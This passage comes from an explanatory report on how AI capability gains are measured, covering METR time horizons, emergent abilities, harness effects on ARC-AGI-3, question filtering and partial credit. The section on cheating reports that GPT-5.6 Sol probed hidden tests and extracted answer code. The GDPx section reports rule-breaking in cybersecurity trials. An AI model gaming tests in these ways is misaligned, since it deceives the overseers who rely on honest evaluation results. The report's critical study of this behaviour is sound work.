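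Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that doesn't require anyone to count steps. An agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task in human time, then

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Under the constant-hazard model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. The model also predicts that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is about a third of the one at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across AI models, however, METR found the 80% horizon to be four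 to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, more than the predicted factor of about three.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. Compared with a constant hazard, a k of 0.6 raises the success rate from 6% to 20% on a task four times as long as the agent's time horizon, and lowers it from 93% to 84% on a task a tenth as long as the horizon.

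Ord himself noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could create this pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It then succeeds on about 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only about 4% at four hours. From the averages alone, the agent's hazard would seem to fall as it worked, although it was constant on every task.

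Zhao shows mathematically that a curve of average success against task length can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeated runs of the same task can, under certain assumptions, because a model that fails a hard task will tend to fail it again. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard declines within tasks and some evidence that it rises, at least for five frontier models in the older of two datasets. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The work is a recent single-author preprint, and its assumptions can't be checked with the existing data.

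The shape of the curve matters most for jobs that need to succeed almost every time. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% time horizon at a twentieth of the length given by METR's curve, although both fit the data about equally well. Testers therefore have to run a long job to know whether a model can do it reliably.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over sudden gains long before the current frontier models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. For example, versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could hardly do three-digit addition if they had fewer than 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

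When a model fails a task, experts can settle on the wrong explanation. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it was shown one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without those design changes, by being much larger.

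Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. When an answer earns credit only if every token is right, small gains in accuracy on each token multiply, like the gains on each check in the legal tasks described earlier. A measure that gives credit for each token shows steady improvement.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains. They had also found that models gave increasing probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered the scoring an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require models to get every token of a long answer right.

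Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict scoring and increased the number of attempts. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until a fixed number r have passed, and then estimates the success rate as r divided by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per item, they detected success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test. These rates rose steadily with model size, roughly according to

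success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to each task. They used smaller models to predict the programming score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%. Their estimates tend to be too high when sampling stops after one or two successes, because an early lucky pass has a large effect, but this bias doesn't explain why the rates rose with model size.

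This is good evidence that models have some abilities, at very low success rates, before anyone notices them. Not every curve is predictable, though. On some tasks, the success rate accelerated faster than the formula allows, even with this fine measurement. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides small success rates.

Other studies found jumps that don't depend on the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who concluded that abilities appear once a model's training error falls below a certain level and that smoother measures don't remove the tipping point. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the jump happened while a single model was being trained. On problems the starting model had never solved, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, then jumped to nearly 100%. Small gains had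 built up before the jump because the researchers first trained the model with partial credit.

Whether emergent abilities appear suddenly is still contested, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The answer probably differs by task, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues. Scoring explains many of the earlier jumps in performance but can't explain all of them.

The old dispute also has limited bearing on new releases, because it mostly concerned similar models of different sizes. Successive frontier models can also differ in their training methods and tools, so smooth improvement with size doesn't imply smooth progress between releases.

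### Whether a smooth change makes the jump less real

If the four models in the 500-step table came out one after another, their reliability on each step would improve smoothly. At $5 for each attempt at the whole job and $2 for each check, as before, one finished job would cost about $1,070 with the first model, $86 with the second, $24 with the third and $12 with the fourth. A customer who would otherwise pay a person $100 for the job would have good reason to use the second model but not the first.

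The jump in what the customer can do is real even though the models changed gradually, just as adding the last metre of a bridge opens it to traffic. A sudden new use therefore doesn't imply a sudden change inside the models. Someone who had measured the success rate on each step, or made enough attempts at the whole job, could have predicted the new use.

Users' impressions are less reliable about when the change happened. Someone who tries the job once with each model is most likely to see the first success with the fourth, although the job became worth delegating with the second. They have a 26% chance of seeing the first success with the third model and a 26% chance of seeing no success with any model. Two careful users could therefore disagree about which release made the difference only because one was luckier.

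### How test conditions change the verdict

More attempts reduce random error, but they don't correct a bad set-up. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, express this by splitting a score into several parts:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Repeating the same test averages out only the last part. The others shift the result in the same direction every time. A model that fails 1,000 times because its harness deletes its notes has a success rate below 0.3% in that harness, but its rate may be high in another. Budgets can have the same effect. *POPE* (2026) warns that a low limit on answer length cuts off attempts before they finish and makes easy problems look hard.

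ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large these effects can be. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its customers use the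 same settings. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, so the official harness had made at least that one possible task look impossible.

GPT-6 Astra was then tested with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

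| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used a different harness for each model, and admits that TNW had printed it too. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, and the harness can't explain that large gain of 54.9 points. It is harder to say how much of the remaining distance to 99.9% is new, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar settings but on a different set of games.

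ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Showing that no earlier model could do a task requires testing the earlier models with their developers' features too. Otherwise the improvement may come from the harness rather than the model.

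Choosing among set-ups after seeing the results can also inflate a score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's score was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.9% in the published version. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy blamed such shifting figures on rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may just have switched from the maximum-effort result to the best one. The choice made little difference here, but it could matter a great deal for a task near the limit of a model's ability.

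Scores on ordinary programming tests also depend on the harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the harness, also called a scaffold, moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch runs 484 of the benchmark's tasks, so 15 points is about 73 tasks that a model appears able or unable to do depending on the harness. By comparison, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differed by 3.7 points on the same benchmark.

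A faulty set-up can also make an impossible task look possible. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's full version history, including changes made after the bug report, and the model had looked up the fixes.

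## Tests built from tasks that current models cannot do

A benchmark can record a first success only if it contains tasks that earlier models failed, and most test designers did not choose tasks for that purpose. Some now start from such tasks. METR adds longer tasks until no model can complete the longest ones. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly. Mathematicians have set problems that are unsolved or whose solutions are unpublished. The table compares these designs with partial credit, a scoring method that testers can add to any of them.

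| Design | What it can detect | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks ordered by length | Longer jobs coming within reach | Paying people to do the long tasks | Too few long tasks, and cheating on them |
| Questions that models failed | Correct answers that earlier models missed | Experts to write and review questions | First scores too low, and a build-up of faulty questions |
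| Unsolved or unpublished problems | Results beyond the published record | Experts to check each claimed solution | Too few successes to compare models |
| Partial credit on long jobs | Progress before the first completion | Dividing each job into parts and grading them | Credit for easy parts while a crucial one still fails |

### Ordering tasks by length

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

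Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is the curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If t is the human time, h the 50% time horizon and β the slope, it can take this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%:

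t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives an 88% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a 20-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is about two hours.

A flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Someone who gave it long jobs and could retry failures could have seen a large improvement, while someone who needed reliable results on half-hour jobs would not have. Both horizons come from the same noisy curve, so the contrast may be less sharp than it appears.

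A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A newly possible task would most likely come from the group it always failed, and the horizon alone is not enough to identify that task.

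The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a project than someone who works on it every day. But leaving out people who fail may remove those who would have needed the most time, which would make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had been timed doing only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR relied on estimated times for the other 26.

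Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for existing models, although the models themselves were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so a trend in time horizons depends partly on which tasks the testers include.

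A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger collection as nearly saturated. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

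Saturation makes scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together below 100%, but it makes METR's time horizon estimates less certain. METR needs failures on long tasks to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A model with an 80% success rate on tasks of that length would solve all five about a third of the time, leaving no clear upper limit on its horizon. Repeated runs help only a little, since runs of the same task usually end the same way. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

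One remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, and many of these people would have to take a month off from their jobs.

Marcus objects that the test has reached its limit only because METR chose a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. The 80% horizon can therefore still track improvements in reliability. It is less useful for spotting first successes, because a model may go from completing no two-day jobs to completing half of them long before it reaches 80%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many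 more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### When models cheat

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or breaks the task's rules to get a better result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

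Depending on how METR treated these runs, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

No way of scoring runs in which a model cheats is fully satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, though it may have found a quicker way. Leaving the run out assumes the model's honest runs are a fair sample, but models may cheat most on the tasks that are hardest for them. The best solution is to fix the bug that allowed the cheating and run the task again, which shows what the model does without the shortcut. METR believes the prompts in its harness can affect how often models cheat.

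### METR's new tasks

In November 2026, METR published results from a revised set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added tasks estimated to take people much longer, and others without a single correct answer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon has moved beyond the old 16-hour limit, but METR's estimates of how long the tasks would take people now matter even more.

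Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. People had to grade the test designs, which is slower than automatic grading and leaves more room for disagreement. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

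### Benchmark tasks and real work

Critics had long argued that METR's tasks differ too much from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR had itself listed many of the differences. Its tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running tests.

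In his November essay, Naam uses companies' internal data to measure the gap. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

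Part of this gap depends on who is timed. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster than the programmers METR hires. A full tenfold difference would leave a gap of about 3.3 times at OpenAI, or less than two doublings. METR itself warns against reading the time horizon as the length of work that an experienced employee could hand over to a model. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against that reading, and against forecasts that depend on it, than against METR's measurements.

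The choice of success rate also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks on their own in March and October. We can calculate rough time horizons by treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and drawing METR's curve through both points.

| 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Calculated 50% horizon | Calculated 80% horizon |
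|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's trend is only slightly faster. The 80% horizon hardly changed, which agrees with Naam's finding that progress inside OpenAI at that success rate was much slower than forecasts implied. This calculation uses only two data points for each month, and the 80% values are especially uncertain because they are extrapolated far beyond those points. OpenAI also had to estimate both the success rates and the human times, and its staff may have given agents harder work as the models improved.

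Still, the results suggest that agents at OpenAI began to complete many longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Testers can make a hard benchmark more cheaply by collecting many questions and discarding those that current models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, used such a filter. The filter leaves new models plenty of room to improve, but it also makes the models used for filtering look worse than they are, partly through regression to the mean.

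Even without bad luck, a test built from questions that one model fails can make that model look worse than an equally good one. Suppose models A and B can each answer 50 of 100 candidate questions, including 25 that both can answer. If a tester keeps only the 50 questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they were equally good on the original set. If B came out a year after A, the result would look like a large advance. Using several models in the filter makes the test less unfair to any one of them, but it still selects for weaknesses they share.

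The filter also keeps faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in the test. In a hypothetical example, a tester starts with 1,000 questions and keeps those that five models all fail in one independent attempt each.

| Type of question | Submitted | Each model's success rate | Kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable by current models | 600 | 60% | 6 |
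| Too hard for current models | 350 | 2% | 316 |
| Wrong official answer | 50 | 0% | 50 |

Filtering raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 13%. The models would score 37% on the submitted questions and less than 3% on those that remain. Expert reviewers can remove some of the faulty questions, but they have to find them among questions that are difficult by design. If the faulty questions stay in the test, no model can legitimately score much above 87%, and later models will seem to stop improving near that score.

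Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best systems went from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% later that year. Lee gives a higher starting point, 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and reports 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 in April 2026.

Comparing these gains with those on other tests can help show whether the filter exaggerates them. Over about the same period as the rise from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, Bengio and colleagues report a rise from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond. In log-odds, which make changes near the floor and ceiling easier to compare, the gain was 1.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.1 on FrontierMath and 0.6 on GPQA Diamond. Models clearly improved on all three, and most on Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had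 selected questions that models failed.

We would expect this pattern if the filter had inflated the gain, but it isn't proof. Scores on the exam may rise more than scores on the other tests for the same improvement in ability, or the exam may cover subjects in which models improved faster. A tester could find out by keeping a random sample of the submitted questions, including those that models got right, and running every new model on it. If scores rose much faster on the filtered set than on the hard part of the sample, the filter would explain some of the difference.

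The filter matters less for results on single questions. When a new model repeatedly answers a question correctly and the old model repeatedly fails it, the evidence is the same however the question was chosen. The filter does bias the count of such questions, because nobody selected questions that the old model answers correctly and the new one fails.

### Problems without a published solution

A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem, and it can't easily have memorised one that was never published. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians used unpublished solutions in First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time while others tried the questions on AI models.

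Because the authors had the answers, they knew each question was solvable. They still had to judge the attempts, since a correct proof can follow a different route from theirs and a wrong one can look convincing. OpenAI at first thought its model had probably answered one question correctly, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined the proof. Such a test also works only once, because later models may have seen the published answers in training.

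FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, avoids the second problem for as long as its questions remain unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget (the 3% reported earlier) and reportedly five across all attempts. Results need to include the budget because more attempts give a model more chances to succeed. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Comparing one model's fixed-budget score with everything another model has solved would therefore unfairly favor the second model.

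The larger number may be the relevant one for someone who wants the theorem rather than a ranking of models. A proof needs to be found only once, so even a very low success rate can be useful if checking is cheap. At $5 an attempt and a 1% success rate, each solution costs about $500 if a program checks the proofs almost for free, but about $100,000 if an expert who charges $1,000 a day spends a day checking each attempt. A program can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone must first make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

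The testers also have to search the literature after each success, because a problem can be listed as open when nobody has noticed an old solution. This happened in 2025 with Erdős problems that a model was wrongly said to have solved. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different ability from proving the theorem. Some open problems have also attracted little attention, so they belong with the untried tasks discussed earlier rather than the impossible ones.

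Two successes out of 68 are consistent with success rates from about 0.4% to 10%. Suppose a successor solved the same two problems and three more under the same budget. If the two models were equally good, and each of those three problems was equally likely to be solved by either model alone, the successor would solve all three one time in eight. The dozens of problems that neither model solved would not help to compare them, because a nearly complete proof scores zero, the same as no progress at all.

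Two successes can't establish Astra's general success rate, but they can show that it solved problems that had been open. To show that the problems are newly possible, testers would also have to run earlier models on them without letting those models see the new proofs.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem from Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems. An expert would have needed an estimated one to three months to solve it. A time horizon of months would require the model to succeed on about half of the tasks of that length, so this one solution doesn't show that the model has reached it.

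### Partial credit before the first completion

If testers score long practical jobs only as pass or fail, they miss partial progress, just as they do with a near-complete proof. Partial credit can show this progress, as in the dispute over emergent abilities.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether models can rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. Bogaart and colleagues report that models can work on their own for weeks at a time, and that the best score as of July 2026 was 56%. The scoring method matters a great deal on tasks this large, because testers can count only finished programs or give partial credit for the parts that work. With partial credit, an average of 56% could come from a model that finishes just over half of the programs, or from one that gets just over half of every program right and finishes none.

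Partial credit may give warning of a first completion, depending on whether the model fails the same parts of a task in every run. The table compares two cases for a job with 20 equally weighted parts. In one, the model's failures on different parts are independent, and the failed parts vary between runs. In the other, it fails the same parts every time.

| Average credit | Jobs completed if the failures vary | Jobs completed if the same parts always fail |
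|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% |

If different parts fail in different runs, a rise in average credit from 70% to 80% is an early warning. Hardly any run succeeds yet, but the model can already do every part and only needs to become more reliable. If the same parts always fail, the rise doesn't indicate when the whole job will become possible. Credit could stay at 95% for years because no model can do the last part, or the next release could do that part and complete the job.

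Testers can distinguish the two cases by recording results for each part over many runs. The completion rate can't be higher than the success rate on the worst part, however good the average is. If the model has never succeeded at one part, the success rate on that part matters more than the total. This works only if the task really requires each part. A model that earns credit for creating the right files and following the format may be no closer to a working program. When steps must be completed in order, as in AISI's 32-step simulated attack, testers also can't measure how well a model would do on later steps if it gets stuck early.

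Grades can also measure progress on judgement tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's graders described recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have shown no change, since there were none. But people assigned the grades, so a change in their standards could look like a change in the models.

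METR has also tried a task with no fixed endpoint, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to improve and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%.

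Each 1% speedup took human contributors about $2,500 worth of work, according to METR's very uncertain estimate. METR uses this to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The results ranged from $0 to $3,300. A graded measure like this can detect a model's first small contribution long before the model could win the contest, if testers repeat their measurements often enough to rule out noise.

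GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on 2 November 2026, tests long jobs in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. In finance, for instance, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), models have up to eight hours per task and use their developers' own harnesses where possible. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%.

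| Model | Score | Average cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

The last column divides cost by score and leaves out the cost of checking. On this measure, Gemini 4 Carbon, which came second, is by far the best value. Whether any of these prices is worth paying depends on what a person would charge for the tasks the models complete, which are probably among the easier ones.

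Low scores on GDPx don't always mean a model lacks the ability. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra ranks first when cybersecurity, biology and alignment are excluded. A refused task counts as a failure, so a later release with looser filters could appear to gain an ability the earlier one already had. Success can also be misleading, as with METR's cheating runs. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials within GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one rule of the task.

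Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. These fields have the most room for a first success, but a score of zero doesn't show whether a model is close to one. Recording which parts of the legal tasks models already complete, and which parts no model has completed, would give a better indication.

SemiAnalysis obtained the GDPx tasks from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These start-ups know which work is commercially valuable and where models struggle, but they may profit from showing weaknesses that their products could fix. If developers buy similar data, scores may rise faster on GDPx than on comparable work elsewhere. SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months, and running the old models on each new version would help show how much of the rise carries over to new tasks.

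## How users and researchers find new capabilities by trying tasks

A fixed test contains only tasks chosen in advance, so it can miss a new ability that nobody thought to look for. Users try their own tasks, including many that no program could grade. Most do this casually, but some follow procedures regular enough to count as methods.

### Failure lists

The simplest method is to write down each task that a model fails and try it again on later models. Willison recommends this and credits the tip to Ethan Mollick. In July 2024, *Gradually, then Suddenly*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, suggested that people and organisations keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI can almost, but not yet, do. Nearly possible tasks are better for this purpose because a task far beyond every model could stay on the list for years without showing any progress.

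Mollick describes using AI to graph digital and film camera sales from figures in an old PDF. GPT-4 had done poorly on similar tasks earlier that year, and it produced nonsense again, partly because the figures were in vertical columns. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost no mistakes, and he decided to use AI for such tasks from then on. A benchmark would have shown this change only if it had included items on reading columns of figures from old documents.

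Users can run out of tasks that models fail, as Willison nearly had by November 2025. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, he tested it for about five and a half hours and had trouble finding real tasks it couldn't do, according to GonioAI's *Claude Fable 5 Lands* (2026). Replacement tasks have to be harder, so they usually take longer to run and check.

### One prompt for every model

Willison also gives each new model the same request: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format in which code describes the shapes, so a model that only writes text can still draw. AI Engineer's *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles* reports that he had counted 30 significant releases in six months and found leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. Anyone can compare two of the drawings at a glance. He thought GPT-5.1 drew worse bicycles than GPT-5, and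 with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 left out the spokes.

The drawings become harder to rank as they improve. Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, asks which model is better if one puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels. Willison has since added a longer, more demanding prompt, much as Epoch AI added a harder tier to FrontierMath.

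Drawing a pelican on a bicycle is now such a well-known test that developers might train their models to do it. For *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) had seven models draw all 48 combinations of eight animals and six vehicles three times each, and another model rated the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd. That low rank doesn't rule out training, because the combination may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore also checked whether any developer's model drew it better than expected from that model's drawings of pelicans on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles. None did by a statistically significant margin.

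This is reassuring, but the confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 points, so the study could have missed a smaller boost. Castillo also compared each developer with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained equally for the pelican, his analysis would have attributed the improvement to an easier drawing. The low ranking makes that less likely. He acknowledges that he couldn't detect training on SVG drawings in general, which he says Google does openly.

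Mollick repeatedly tests AI models with the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi". *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, published in One Useful Thing, shows the image generator Midjourney's results improving from melted fur at the start of 2022 to excellent photorealism in 2025. He has also given the prompt to video generators and to language models that had to draw with TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. People can use a short prompt to follow an ability across different kinds of system, while most benchmarks suit only one kind.

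Mollick shows the best of the first four images. If a model draws a good otter 30% of the time, at least one of four will be good 76% of the time. His series therefore shows what someone can get in a few tries, which is often what a user wants to know, but it overstates how often a single try succeeds.

### Doing the same work twice

A drawing is weak evidence of how well a model does professional work. Goedecke often gives a coding agent the same task he is doing himself. If the agent fails, he has lost little time, and if it succeeds, he gets a useful second opinion and may learn of something he missed. Because he is solving the same problem, he can judge the parts of an answer that an automatic test would not check. However, he has to do a lot of real work before he knows whether a model is good. When he wrote, he was still deciding whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1-Codex was worth the effort.

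Running models side by side is quicker. Mollick gave three leading models a passage from *Hamlet* about flowers called "long purples", which maidens call "dead men's fingers" and shepherds give "a grosser name". He asked what other name the passage referred to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as GPT-4o on many benchmarks, but it was the only one of the three to answer about the obscene name, which Shakespeare leaves out.

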